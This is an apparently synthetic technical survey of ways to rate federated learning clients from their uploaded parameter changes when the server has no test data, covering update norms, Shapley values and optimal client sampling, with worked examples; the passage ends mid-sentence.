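# Rating federated learning clients from their uploaded parameter changes when the server has no test data

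## Federated training without test data at the server

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a coordinating server only the resulting changes in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The server combines these changes into a new shared model and sends it out for the next cycle. McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 Google was using the method for next-word prediction on its phone keyboard and the Chinese bank WeBank was using it to detect money laundering.

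The data never leave the clients, so the server cannot inspect them to check which clients have good data. Often it also has no labelled examples (inputs with the correct answer attached) for testing the parameter changes that clients upload. Some methods therefore rate clients from those changes alone.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard training algorithm is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed. At the start of round $t$ the server selects a set of clients $S_t$ and sends them the global model, a vector of parameters $x_t$. Each client $i$ then runs stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of its examples, works out which way to nudge each parameter to reduce the error on that batch, makes the nudge, and goes on to the next batch. When it stops it has local parameters $x_{t,i}$. The client's update is the difference between where it ended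 and where it began:

$$\Delta_{t,i} = x_{t,i} - x_t$$

The server averages the updates, giving client $i$ the weight $p_i$, and adds the result to the global model:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\sum_{i \in S_t} p_i \, \Delta_{t,i}}{\sum_{i \in S_t} p_i}$$

The fraction is the aggregate update. In the usual version, $p_i$ is proportional to the number of training examples that client $i$ reports. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, currently at 2.0. One client trains on 100 examples and ends at 2.4, and another trains on 300 and ends at 1.8. Their updates are 0.4 and −0.2, so the aggregate update is (100 × 0.4 − 300 × 0.2) / 400 = −0.05, and the next global model is 1.95. Real models are much larger. A small network for reading handwritten digits in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had 1,663,370 parameters, so each update was a list of that many numbers.

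Averaging parameters works only because all clients in a round start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-reading models on separate samples of 600 examples, for 240 steps each. The average of the two models performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either model alone. The common starting point also lets a server meaningfully compare one client's update with another's.

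### How clients differ

Client data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when each client's examples are like a random sample of all the training examples. Formally, for any fixed parameters, the expected error on a client's data equals the error on everyone's data. When this doesn't hold, the data are non-IID, and a client's own error can be an arbitrarily poor estimate of the overall error.

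*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists several ways in which client data can fail to be IID. Clients may have different mixes of labels, since photographs of kangaroos, for example, come from Australia or from zoos. The same label may go with different inputs, as when parked cars are under snow only in some regions. People may also label the same input differently because of taste or local habit, and some clients have far more data than others. These differences make clients harder to rate, because an update unlike the rest suggests a fault or a very small dataset when clients are IID, but when they are not, it may equally come from the only client with examples of some class.

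The number of clients matters too. When the clients are organisations, Avent and colleagues give a typical number of 2 to 100. These clients are almost always available, the server can address each by name, and they take part round after round. When the clients are phones, there are a million to ten billion devices, and about 50 to 5,000 of them train in each round. The server usually cannot address a particular phone, a phone will probably take part in a task only once, and 5% or more of the participants drop out during a round. A rating that needs a record of past rounds is therefore practical for a group of hospitals but mostly impractical for a keyboard app.

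### Why servers rate clients, and why they lack test data

One purpose of rating clients is to select those that will improve the model fastest when the server can take only some of them. Random selection doesn't account for the differences between clients. *Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 136,000 smartphones in which these differences cut model accuracy by up to 9.2% and made training take 2.64 times as long.

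Ratings can also be used to decide payment, especially among organisations. Participants may be business competitors, and a bank with good data has little reason to join if a rival that contributes almost nothing receives the same model. Clients can be rewarded with money or with a copy of the model whose quality depends on their contribution. Equal payment would also reward free riders, clients that upload made-up updates without training. Servers can also use ratings to set the weights $p_i$ in the average, or to exclude clients whose data are mislabelled or whose updates are malicious. Selecting clients requires only a rough ranking, but paying them requires ratings that can justify the size of each share to those who receive small ones.

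The obvious way to rate a client is to test its model on validation data, labelled examples that nobody trained on. But federated learning is most useful when the server's own data poorly represent the clients' data. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that people write differently in chat messages than on Wikipedia, and that photographs on phones differ from those on Flickr. The labels also arise on the device, when the user types the next word or deletes a picture. Among hospitals or banks, the confidentiality rules that prevent pooling training data can also prevent pooling test data.

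Even when a server has some labelled data, that data may be biased. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, give both missing and biased validation data as reasons to do without a validation set. Bias can be the worse problem because it is harder to notice. For example, if the test set contains no cases of a rare disease, the one hospital that has such cases will look useless.

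### What a rating could estimate

"Contribution" has several competing definitions. Let $v(S)$ be the test accuracy of a model trained on the data of a group of clients $S$, let $N$ be the group of all $n$ clients, and set $v$ of the empty group to zero. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning*, define these three quantities, among others:

- Standalone accuracy, $v(\{i\})$, is what client $i$ achieves by training alone.
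- The leave-one-out effect, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, is the accuracy lost when client $i$ stays away and everyone else trains.
- The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages the gain from adding client $i$ over all the groups it could join:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

Equivalently, the Shapley value of client $i$ is the average increase in accuracy when that client joins, taken over all possible orders in which clients join one at a time.

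These definitions can give very different results when two clients have identical data. Suppose clients A and B have the same 350 pictures of the digits 0 to 6, and client C has 350 pictures of the digits 7 to 9. Suppose also that a model recognises exactly the digits in its training data, and that all ten digits are equally common in the test.

| | Client A | Client B | Client C |
|---|---|---|---|
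| Standalone accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Share of all examples | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A and B have by far the best standalone accuracy, but removing either one doesn't change the joint model's accuracy, because the other still supplies the same digits. Removing both would lower it by 0.70. Chen and colleagues object to the leave-one-out effect because it treats every client as the last to arrive, so clients with similar and valuable data all score low. The Shapley value splits the credit between A and B, since A adds 0.70 in the half of all orders where it arrives before B and nothing in the other half.

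Nishio, Shinkuma and Mandayam (2020), in *Estimation of Individual Device Contributions for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, ran an experiment similar to this one on the MNIST handwritten digits. Two clients each had 350 examples sampled from the digits 0 to 6, and a third had 350 of the digits 7 to 9. Removing the third client limited accuracy to at most 0.7, while removing just one of the other two did not. The third client therefore had the highest leave-one-out score, and the other two had nearly equal scores. Rating clients by their number of examples gave all three the same score, and multiplying that number by the number of classes put the third client last.

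Other targets cannot be measured by the accuracy of a finished model alone. Selecting clients for speed means reducing the number of rounds the model needs to reach a given accuracy. Some selection methods in Fu and colleagues' survey favour clients on whose data the current model still makes large errors, and such a client might do poorly alone. Another target is honesty, meaning whether a client trained on real data as agreed. Client B is honest but has a leave-one-out effect of zero, so a server that expelled low scorers as cheats would expel it.

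Clients can also improve a model in ways other than accuracy. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) estimated clients' Shapley values for the model's tolerance of noisy data, its resistance to adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes) and its fairness between demographic groups. No client ranked first on every measure, and scores on different measures were largely independent of one another.

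### What validation data would permit

With a good validation set, a server can add a single client's update to the global model and test the result. It can also average the updates with and without that client's and compare the resulting models. Nishio and colleagues made this second comparison in every round and summed the differences. Their method requires no further training or communication, since the server already has the updates, and it took 46–49% less computation than retraining without each client in turn. It was less reliable for clients with only 50 examples, whose updates sometimes brought a large but temporary improvement.

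Exact Shapley values require the accuracy of every possible group of clients. With $n$ clients there are $2^n$ groups, which is 256 for eight clients and more than a billion for thirty, so most methods test only a sample of these groups. A recent example is FedOwen, from *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025). It reduces the number of tests but still relies on a small evaluation set at the server.

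Chen and colleagues compared the definitions in 2024 on tabular data such as census records and card transactions, mostly with eight clients. They removed clients in order, highest score first, and measured how quickly the accuracy of the remaining group fell. Shapley values did best overall. Standalone accuracy nearly matched them when clients differed only in the amount of data, but did only moderately well when the mix of labels differed. Leave-one-out was barely better than random removal when only the amount of data differed, a setting where the remaining clients could make up for any missing client.

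Even with test data, the scores can be unstable. Shapley estimates for the same clients change when the server uses a different rule to combine updates. To reduce this variation, Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026), in *FedRandom*, chose the rule at random each round and averaged the estimates over many training runs. Across 324 simulated settings, this gave a smaller spread than averaging over eight fixed rules in 94% of cases. However, they treated each client's share of the data as its true contribution, which is reasonable only if examples are about equally useful.

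*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) assumes a representative test set. It suggests that clients could generate synthetic examples resembling their own data and send them to the server, which would merge them into such a set. The clients' scores would then depend on examples that the clients themselves supplied.

### Why reported data size is no substitute

Federated averaging already rates clients crudely, by the number of examples each one reports. The server cannot easily check this number. If ten clients have equal amounts of data and one claims three times its real amount, its weight in the average rises from 10% to 25%. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) simulated such a client in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*. It was one of 100 clients with non-IID data, ten of which trained in each round. On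 CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the false report lowered the global model's accuracy by 2.58% under federated averaging and by 3.2% to 3.79% under three other algorithms. Clients have more reason to inflate the number when their payment also depends on it.

Even if clients reported their sample counts honestly, the counts would not always be enough to rate them. Fu and colleagues consider the number of samples a valid measure when every sample has the same quality, as with IID data. In Chen and colleagues' tests, sample count was a solid replacement for accuracy when clients differed only in how much data they had, and a moderate one when their labels differed. It did not help against clients that had flipped their labels, because flipping labels doesn't change the count.

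### Where data-free scores belong

*A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Soltani, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) classifies evaluation methods by architecture and by approach. The architecture is centralised if one server or task owner does the evaluating, and decentralised if clients or third parties do it. The approach may use facts about the data, such as size or label counts; the utility of a model, meaning its loss or accuracy; Shapley values; or statistical metrics, chiefly distances and similarities between parameters or gradients.

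In this scheme, a data-free score, which the server computes only from uploaded updates, is a centralised statistical metric. The same category also includes a method that compares each client's model with one trained on IID data at the server, and another that tests clients' models on a benchmark dataset. Both of these methods need data that the server does not have in this setting.

Decentralised evaluation uses the clients' own test data, so the server needs none, but it must trust the results they report. Soltani and colleagues warn that evaluators can easily return false results. The problem is worse under secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues note that only the client itself can then subtract its update from the total, so it ends up reporting its own leave-one-out score. A server that sees individual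 updates can score clients without relying on their reports. The simplest data-free score in the survey is the distance between a client's parameters before and after local training, with a larger distance taken as a sign of better data.

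## Rating clients by how far their parameters move

The norm of a client's update is the straight-line distance between its parameters before and after local training. From the global model $x_t$ and client $i$'s trained parameters $x_{t,i}$, the server computes

$$\|\Delta_{t,i}\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \left(x_{t,i,j} - x_{t,j}\right)^2}$$

where $j$ runs over the model's $d$ parameters. Suppose a model with three parameters starts the round at (1.0, 0.5, −2.0) and a client returns (1.2, 0.1, −1.6). The update is (0.2, −0.4, 0.4), the squares add up to 0.36, and the norm is 0.6. A second client with the update (−0.2, 0.4, −0.4) also gets 0.6, although it moved every parameter the opposite way and an equal average of the two would leave the model where it was.

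Calculating this distance requires no labels and little computation. In *FedCW*, Wu, Pei and Li (2026) use it to rank clients. For $N$ clients, the work grows in proportion to $Nd$, plus $N \log N$ for sorting, which they consider negligible compared with sending the parameters.

Timing is a bigger problem, because a client's norm is available only after the client has trained. To choose clients for the coming round, the server must therefore use old norms or have every client train first. According to Fu and colleagues, most selection methods predict a client's score and correct it the next time that client takes part.

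### Larger differences as a sign of better data

In *Participant Selection for Federated Learning With Heterogeneous Data in Intelligent Transport System* (online 2022, in print January 2023), Zhao, Chang and colleagues built Newt, a client selection system for networks of vehicles. Newt scores clients by the before-and-after parameter distance described in Soltani and colleagues' survey. Soltani and colleagues treat a larger distance as better, on the grounds that clients with IID data have larger parameter differences than clients with non-IID data. Fu and colleagues list the same score and present the link between a large difference and a high contribution as an assumption.

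Zhao and colleagues also added a size-related ratio to Newt's score, so that it reflects both the distribution and the amount of a client's data. Size matters because a client with a lot of data takes longer to train, and the other clients in the round have to wait for it. Newt also controls how often the server reselects clients. On several versions of FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with different degrees of heterogeneity, the whole system beat the baseline methods by as much as 20%.

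Newt did much less well in a later test by Wijethilake, Mahmood and Sheng (2025), reported in *FedCLF*. They used CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, five of which trained in each of 100 rounds, and divided the images among the clients in eight ways, from IID to strongly non-IID, with equal or unequal amounts per client. Newt did notably well on only one split, a mildly non-IID one with unequal amounts, and even there its accuracy later dropped significantly. Wijethilake and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which selects clients by their training loss and beat random selection by up to 16% on the most uneven splits. They also used different images than Zhao and colleagues did. Still, a score that reliably picked out good data should have helped on more than one split.

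### Other measures of movement

The plain norm treats a change of 0.01 the same way whether the parameter started at 0.01 or at 10. Normalised model divergence instead averages the relative changes:

$$\frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left| \frac{x_{t,i,j} - x_{t,j}}{x_{t,j}} \right|$$

Fu and colleagues trace this measure to Gaia, a 2017 system for machine learning across distant sites. If a client's divergence is small, the server can ignore its update as insignificant. But the division makes the measure sensitive to parameters close to zero. A parameter that moves from 0.001 to 0.011 adds 10 to the sum, while one that moves from 1 to 1.01 adds only 0.01, though both changed by the same amount.

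Another variant is the norm of the gradient, the vector that gives how the loss changes with each parameter. Fu and colleagues call it equivalent to the difference between the parameters before and after training. The two measures rank clients identically when each client takes a single step at the same learning rate $\eta$, since the norm of the update is then $\eta$ times the norm of the gradient. Over many steps the gradients can partly cancel, so the two measures may rank clients differently.

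Some methods look at the gradient of each example separately. Importance sampling, which picks data or clients more often if they matter more to an estimate, gives a client with $n_i$ examples the score

$$\sqrt{n_i \left(\|g_1\|^2 + \dots + \|g_{n_i}\|^2\right)}$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss on example $k$. Computing every gradient separately is expensive, so many methods replace the gradient norm with the loss, which the client has anyway and which tends to be large when the gradient is. *Diversity-Aware Client Selection for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (2026) includes a close relative among its selection criteria, the mean squared gradient norm per example:

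$$\operatorname{Tr}(\hat{F}_i) = \frac{\|g_1\|^2 + \dots + \|g_{n_i}\|^2}{n_i}$$

The left-hand side is the trace of the empirical Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's fit is to its parameters.

A client can score high on this measure even if its parameters barely move. If it has two examples with gradients 3 and −3, the mean squared norm is 9, but the average gradient is zero, so a step on both examples together leaves the parameters unchanged. The score is also not strictly data-free, because the server cannot recover the per-example gradients from an update and has to rely on the client to compute and report the score.

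*VARS-FL* (2026) argues that gradient norms and local losses reflect a client's own data distribution rather than its contribution to the global objective, and that favouring clients with high values can make the global model worse when data are non-IID. It proposes measuring how much each client reduces the loss on validation data instead, which a server without test data cannot do.

### Divergence combined with training loss

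If a client's parameters moved a long way, its data may contain something the global model has not yet learned, or the data may simply be bad. One way to add information is to look at the training loss as well. Chen, Tavallaie and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization of Federated Learning's Client Selection for Non-IID Data*, do this in a method called FedGRA. Each client $i$ gets a weight divergence $d_i$ and a loss score $h_i$:

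$$d_i = \|x_t - x_{t,i}\|_2, \qquad h_i = \sqrt{\sum_{e \in E} \text{Loss}_e^2}$$

where $E$ is the set of epochs, or passes over the client's data. The divergence is again the update norm. The client has to report its loss.

FedGRA favors clients with high divergence and low loss. The global model fits common classes well because it has been trained on many examples of them, so a low loss indicates that a client's data resemble those of most other clients. A high divergence indicates data that the model does not yet fit, which are more likely to belong to rare classes. Chen, Tavallaie and colleagues want both kinds of client in training, and describe the two measures as mutually exclusive.

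To combine the measures, they use grey relational analysis, which ranks options by how close they come to an ideal one. For each measure the server takes the best value among the clients and computes how far client $i$ falls short of it, $\delta_i$. The client's mark on that measure is

$$\xi_i = \frac{\delta_{\min} + \rho\,\delta_{\max}}{\delta_i + \rho\,\delta_{\max}}$$

where $\delta_{\min}$ and $\delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest shortfalls over all clients and measures. With $\rho = 0.5$, the value they use, a client that matches the ideal gets 1 and the one farthest from it gets 1/3. Free processor capacity and memory count as two further measures, and the server automatically picks any client that has waited too long.

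FedGRA is meant to change the weights of the measures during training. In the first rounds most clients have similar divergences, so the loss should count more. Later the losses become similar, so divergence should count more. To set the weights, FedGRA computes the entropy of each measure across clients, which is high when the values are nearly equal, and gives a measure with high entropy a low weight. But the published formula for the final grade divides each mark by its weight instead of multiplying by it, which would favour the measure on which clients differ least.

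The experiments used 50 rented cloud machines as clients, each with images of only one class, and ten of them trained in each round. On MNIST with a small network, FedGRA reached 80% accuracy in 19 rounds. Random selection took 62 rounds, and Pow-d, a method that favours clients with the highest loss, took 57. With a larger network, FedGRA reached 90% in 79 rounds, while random selection took 147 and Pow-d took 160. On FMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, FedGRA reached 70% in 65% fewer rounds than random selection with the small network and 54% fewer with the larger one. These gains come from all four measures and the waiting rule together, so they are weak evidence about divergence alone.

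### Disagreement about the sign

In *Fast converging Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Naas and Sigg (2023) compute the same distance between a client's trained parameters and the global model as Newt does, but interpret it in the opposite way. They expect clients with IID data to diverge less than clients with non-IID data.

In their method, the server compares each client's divergence with the mean of its nearest neighbours' divergences. If the gap exceeds the standard deviation of all such gaps, the server counts the update as negative, and otherwise as positive. A client with $a$ positive and $b$ negative updates has a $(a_0 + a)/(a_0 + a + b_0 + b)$ chance of selection, where $a_0$ and $b_0$ are equal starting values. If both start at 1, a client with three positive updates and one negative has a 4/6 chance. The test can flag unusually small divergences as well as large ones. Naas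 and Sigg make an exception for outliers that contribute a lot to the global model, but the server cannot identify these from the norm.

They tried the method on MNIST with ten small computers. When 70% of the devices had non-IID data, the model reached 86% accuracy in 3 rounds, while ordinary federated averaging took 44. With 40% non-IID devices, it reached 87.5% in 5 rounds instead of 8, but took 20 rounds instead of 16 to reach 88.5%. When all devices had IID data, the method made almost no difference.

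Naas and Sigg justify their reading with an inequality that bounds the distance between two clients' parameters by the difference between their class proportions, multiplied by the learning rate and the largest gradient. It implies that clients with similar data end up close to each other. It doesn't bound how far they move from the starting point, so both could move far in the same direction. The inequality therefore doesn't support using distance from the global model to detect non-IID clients, though it doesn't contradict the claim attributed to Zhao and colleagues.

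Soltani and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Zhang and colleagues that also selects clients with small divergence, but measures it from a model the server has trained on an auxiliary IID dataset. A smaller divergence means the client's data are closer to IID, and selecting such clients can speed up convergence.

Both Zhao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues are looking for clients with IID data, and their opposite rules can agree. Suppose a model with two parameters starts at (0, 0), and the server's own training takes it to (4, 0). Three clients train from the same start:

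| Client | Parameters after training | Distance from the start | Distance from the server's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 4.12 | 1.00 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 3.61 |
| C | (0, 5) | 5.00 | 6.40 |

With only A and B, both rules rank A first. Client C has moved farthest from the start, so the rule that rewards movement ranks it first, but Zhang and colleagues' rule ranks it last because it moved in a different direction from the server's model. Their reference model adds information about direction that the distance moved doesn't provide. However, a server with good labeled IID data could test the clients' models directly.

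FedCW, the method of Wu, Pei and Li, allows either sign. The server selects the clients farthest from the global model, on the grounds that they bring more diverse information, and lowers the number of selected clients over time. It then gives client $i$, with $n_i$ examples and distance $d_i$, a weight in the average proportional to

$$n_i \, e^{\beta d_i}$$

A positive $\beta$ gives more weight to clients with larger distances, and a negative $\beta$ gives them less. For two clients with equal amounts of data and distances 1 and 2, $\beta = 1$ gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and $\beta = -1$ swaps them. Wu, Pei and Li recommend positive values for strongly non-IID data and warn that these can make training unstable. With a negative value, the model adapts more slowly but is less affected by extreme clients. The server has to choose between positive and negative values without a test set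 on which to compare them.

In their experiments, the complete method reached 95% accuracy after 100 rounds, while a version without the distance weights stayed below 90%. On MNIST with nearly IID data, FedCW reached 97% and ordinary federated averaging reached 91.5%. That baseline looks weak, because federated averaging reached 98% on MNIST after about two rounds in Chen, Tavallaie and colleagues' experiments when every client had examples of all classes, although the networks may have differed.

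Fu and colleagues found the same disagreement across the wider literature. Some experiments favour clients whose models diverge more from the global model, and others favour those that diverge less. They suggest this is because the applications differ, and note that most of these methods have no theoretical guarantee.

### Optimal client sampling

A proof does support using update norms, but for a different problem. Chen, Horváth and Richtárik (2020), in *Optimal Client Sampling for Federated Learning*, assume that every client in a round trains but only $m$ can upload on average. They ask which uploads the server should receive to keep its result as close as possible to the aggregate update from all clients.

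Each client first sends a single number, its weighted norm $u_i = w_i \|\Delta_i\|$, where $w_i$ is its share of the total weight in the average. The server turns these numbers into probabilities $q_i$. Client $i$ then uploads with probability $q_i$, independently of the others, and divides its weighted update by $q_i$ before sending it. The server adds up what arrives:

$$G = \sum_{i \text{ uploads}} \frac{w_i}{q_i} \Delta_i$$

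Dividing by $q_i$ keeps $G$ unbiased. Client $i$ contributes $(w_i / q_i)\Delta_i$ with probability $q_i$ and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is $w_i \Delta_i$, the same as if every client had uploaded. This holds for any probabilities above zero, so the choice of probabilities affects only how much $G$ varies around the full aggregate.

For one client, the expected squared error is

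$$q_i \left(\frac{1}{q_i} - 1\right)^2 u_i^2 + (1 - q_i)\, u_i^2 = \frac{1 - q_i}{q_i}\, u_i^2$$

The first term covers the case where the client uploads and its update counts for too much, and the second the case where it stays silent. Because the clients decide independently, their errors add up to a total variance of

$$V = \sum_i \frac{u_i^2}{q_i} - \sum_i u_i^2$$

The second sum is fixed, so the server has to minimise the first while the probabilities add up to $m$. Raising $q_i$ slightly reduces the first sum at the rate $u_i^2 / q_i^2$. If this rate were higher for one client than for another, shifting some probability to the first client would lower the variance. At the minimum the rates are therefore equal, which means that $q_i$ is proportional to $u_i$:

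$$q_i = \frac{m\, u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

If four clients have weighted norms of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and there is room for two uploads on average, each client's upload probability is its norm times 2/10, because the norms add up to 10. Uniform sampling would give every client a probability of 0.5.

| Weighted norm | Probability of uploading | Factor applied to the update | Variance | Variance under uniform sampling |
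|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 2 | | 20 | 30 |

The variance falls by a third. To get the same precision from uniform sampling, the server would need 2.4 uploads on average instead of two. When all the norms are equal, the formula reduces to uniform sampling, so there is no gain.

The formula can give a client with a very large norm a probability above 1. With norms 1, 1, 1 and 7, the last client would get 1.4. The server then sets that client's probability to 1 and divides the remaining expected upload among the other three, which get 1/3 each.

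A client with a high norm is therefore sampled more often, but it has no greater weight in the long run. The client with norm 4 uploads four times as often as the client with norm 1, and the factor applied to its update is a quarter as large. A server that took the two largest updates without rescaling them would ignore the other two clients for as long as the norms kept that order. The norm also does not measure the quality of a client's data. If the fourth client had mislabelled all its examples, it would still upload with probability 0.8, because the target is the average over all clients and its update is a large part of that average. *FedPLT* (2026), which reuses the formula, describes it as favouring clients "with stronger contributions to the global update", but a contribution here is the size of a term in a sum, not an improvement in the model.

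### Experiments with optimal client sampling

Chen, Horváth and Richtárik compared the method with uniform sampling and full participation, averaging five runs of each. For images they used FEMNIST, where each client has a similar amount of data. They removed images from some clients to create three unbalanced training sets, because the method should in theory help more when clients differ more. In each round 32 clients trained, and on average three or six uploaded.

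On the first of these sets, with three uploads per round, optimal sampling reached about 85% validation accuracy after clients had sent 6.4 billion bits. With the same communication, neither uniform sampling nor full participation got above 40%. Full participation needed more than eight times as many bits to reach 85%, and uniform sampling needed about as many as full participation or more. Optimal sampling was slightly slower than full participation when measured in rounds rather than bits. Optimal sampling also allowed larger training steps than uniform sampling. Its best local learning rate was 1/8, compared with 1/32 for uniform sampling on the first set and 1/16 on the other two.

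The results were similar for predicting the next character of text in Shakespeare's plays, where each of the 715 clients was a role in a play. With six uploads from 32 clients, or twelve from 128, training needed only as many rounds as with full participation. Chen, Horváth and Richtárik conjecture from this that it is enough for the number of uploads to be on the order of the square root of the number of clients. The method still beat uniform sampling on a version of CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred classes) in which every client had the same number of images.

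They did not compare the method with other selection methods, which they considered unsuitable because those methods break privacy requirements. Their method can meet these requirements because an approximate version needs only sums of the clients' numbers and so works under secure aggregation. The experiments support using norms to save communication, but without that comparison they don't show whether norms select better clients than losses do. The method saves no computation, since every client trains whether or not it uploads. On slow connections, the extra exchange of norms may cancel the time saved. The method also relies on clients to report their norms truthfully.

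The guarantee concerns the average of the updates the clients computed, which may already be skewed. Weng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling*, criticise optimal sampling and related methods for ignoring the skew that arises when clients take different numbers of local steps or some uploads fail. In a simple model with small training steps, they show that federated averaging weights each client by its number of steps times its chance of a successful upload. If one of two equally important clients takes 10 steps and loses 10% of its uploads, while the other takes 30 steps and loses none, their effective weights are 23% and 77%. Sampling by norm doesn't correct this, because it reproduces the average of the clients' updates.

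The preference for large norms also depends on what the server tries to minimise. *HO-FL* (2026) lets the server accept some bias in the average in exchange for less noise. Each client's contribution to the noise includes the randomness of its own training and its distance from the average client. The best sampling rule favours clients that contribute less noise, up to a maximum probability, while keeping all probabilities closer to equal so that the sample still represents everyone. A client whose large update sets it apart from the rest is therefore less likely to be chosen.

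## What the size of an update measures

Some methods that rate clients by update norm treat a large norm as good and others don't, partly because several things affect the norm. These include properties of the client's data, such as how badly the global model fits the data and how many labels are wrong, and training settings, such as the client's learning rate and number of local steps.

### The update as a sum of gradients

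In plain stochastic gradient descent, each step subtracts the batch's gradient, multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$, from the client's parameters. If client $i$ takes $K$ steps with gradients $g_1, \dots, g_K$, its update is

$$\Delta_i = -\eta \, (g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_K)$$

The norm is therefore at most $\eta$ times the sum of the gradients' norms, a limit that *On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives* (2021) uses in a proof. It reaches this limit only if all the gradients point the same way. Squaring the norm shows how much their agreement matters:

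$$\|\Delta_i\|^2 = \eta^2 \left( \sum_{k} \|g_k\|^2 + 2 \sum_{k<l} g_k \cdot g_l \right)$$

Suppose a client takes 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and every gradient has norm 1. The norm of the update is 1 if the gradients all point the same way, 0.1 if they are at right angles to one another, and 0 if the last 50 steps reverse the first 50.

The number of steps usually depends on the amount of data. A client that makes one pass over 600 examples in batches of 10 takes 60 steps, while a client with 6,000 examples takes 600. With batches of 100, the second client would also take 60. When clients train for a fixed number of passes, the norm therefore partly measures dataset size, but different batch sizes can hide differences in the amount of data.

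Training to a good fit can also move the parameters farther from their initial values when there is more data. In *Generalization in Deep Networks*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained networks with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with all the data in one place. The distance from the initial parameters typically grew as $m^{0.25}$ to $m^{0.4}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, so ten times as much data gave about 1.8 to 2.5 times the distance.

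The formula does not hold for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each gradient before applying it. Norms from clients with different optimisers are not comparable even if the learning rates are equal.

### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has one parameter $x$, and a client's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(x - c)^2$. The loss is lowest at $c$, the client's optimum, and its curvature, or second derivative, is 1. The gradient is $x - c$, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Starting from a global parameter of 0, the change after $K$ steps is

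$$\Delta = (1 - 0.9^K)\, c$$

| Client | Optimum | Steps | Learning rate | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Correct labels, more steps | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Correct labels, higher learning rate | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Wrong labels | −3 | 5 | 0.1 | −1.23 |
| Data the model already fits | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The first three clients have the same data, but the norms of their updates differ by more than half. The mislabelled client has the largest norm. An honest client with very unusual cases could also have its optimum at −3, and it would send the server the same update. The last client gets a score of zero no matter how many good examples it has. The global model may even fit that client's data because of the client's own contributions in earlier rounds.

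Dividing each norm by the learning rate and the number of steps does not fully correct for them, because gradients shrink as a client approaches its optimum. The result is 0.82 for the client that took five steps and 0.65 for the one that took ten. The general formula for the norm is $(1 - (1 - \eta h)^K)\,c$, where doubling the curvature $h$ has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. An exact correction would therefore require the curvature, which the server doesn't know and which can differ between clients.

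### Stage of training

If every client has its optimum at 1 and takes five steps, the global parameter is 0.41 after one round. Each client's update is 0.24 in the second round and 0.14 in the third. A client's score thus falls by 41% per round although its data stay the same, so a server that compares one client's norm from an earlier round with another's from a later round will favour the first client.

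*Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2022) tracked gradient norms in each layer while clients trained a chest X-ray classifier. The norms were largest in the first round and changed only slightly and irregularly after that.

With non-IID data the norms need not shrink to zero. If two equally weighted clients have optima at 1 and −1, the best global parameter is 0, and the average of their updates leaves it there. But each client still moves 0.41 in every round. *Faster to the Wrong Answer* (2026), which studies local training with quadratic losses like these, defines heterogeneity by what is left at this point:

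$$\zeta_*^2 = \sum_i p_i \|\nabla f_i(x_*)\|^2$$

Here $f_i$ is client $i$'s loss, $p_i$ is its weight and $x_*$ is the global optimum. At $x_*$ the weighted client gradients add up to zero, but the individual gradients may be large. In the example $\zeta_*^2$ is 1. Late in training, when the global model has little left to learn, update norms may therefore mostly reflect disagreement between clients.

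Client updates partly cancel in ordinary training too. In *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021), the norm of the aggregate update was smaller when the server averaged more clients, and the curves for different numbers of clients overlapped little.

### Gradient noise

Each batch is a random sample of a client's data, so its gradient differs from the gradient on all the client's data. If this noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ at each step of the one-parameter example, the variance of the update is

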